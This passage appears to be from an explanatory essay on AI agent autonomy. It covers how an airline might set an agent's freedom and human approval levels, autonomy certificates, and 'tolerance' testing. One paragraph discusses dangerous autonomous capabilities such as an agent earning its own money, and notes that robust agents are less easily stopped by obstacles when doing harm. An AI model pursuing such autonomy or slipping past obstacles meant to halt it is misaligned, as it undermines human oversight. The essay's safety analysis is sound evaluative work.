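An airline deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs all of these results. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, a company finds the highest level of freedom that the agent's capability allows, then checks whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, the company chooses a lower level, and if even the lowest is too risky, it redesigns the system. A tolerance result could also limit the agent's freedom. For example, if the airline's database fails more often than the agent can tolerate, a supervisor should continue to oversee the agent.

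The decision also depends on whether staff can undo a mistake. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes programmers can reverse, with one that controls a chemical plant. An airline might reasonably let its agent change seats on its own but require approval for refunds. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that no single arrangement of human oversight suits every use.

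Scales of human involvement are better suited to setting rules, such as who must approve what, for an agent that a company has already chosen. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings would invalidate the certificate, but renewal could be faster after a minor change. A tolerance test could provide evidence that a change is minor.

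Tolerance is a poor basis for the risk thresholds at which AI developers require stronger safeguards. These thresholds often concern what a model could do without help, such as earning its own money. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do this after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. An agent with low tolerance may still be dangerous, because someone misusing it can restart its tools and keep its surroundings stable. Safety evaluators should therefore test what the agent can do under good conditions and with some help. High tolerance may even be a concern, because ordinary obstacles would be less likely to stop an agent that was doing something harmful.

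Tolerance alone is most useful for comparing models, as long as each has the same scaffold, tasks, faults and access to human help. Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy can't rank models, because a developer could use the same model to build agents at several levels. Records of use can't rank models either, because the records also depend on who the users are. For example, Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.
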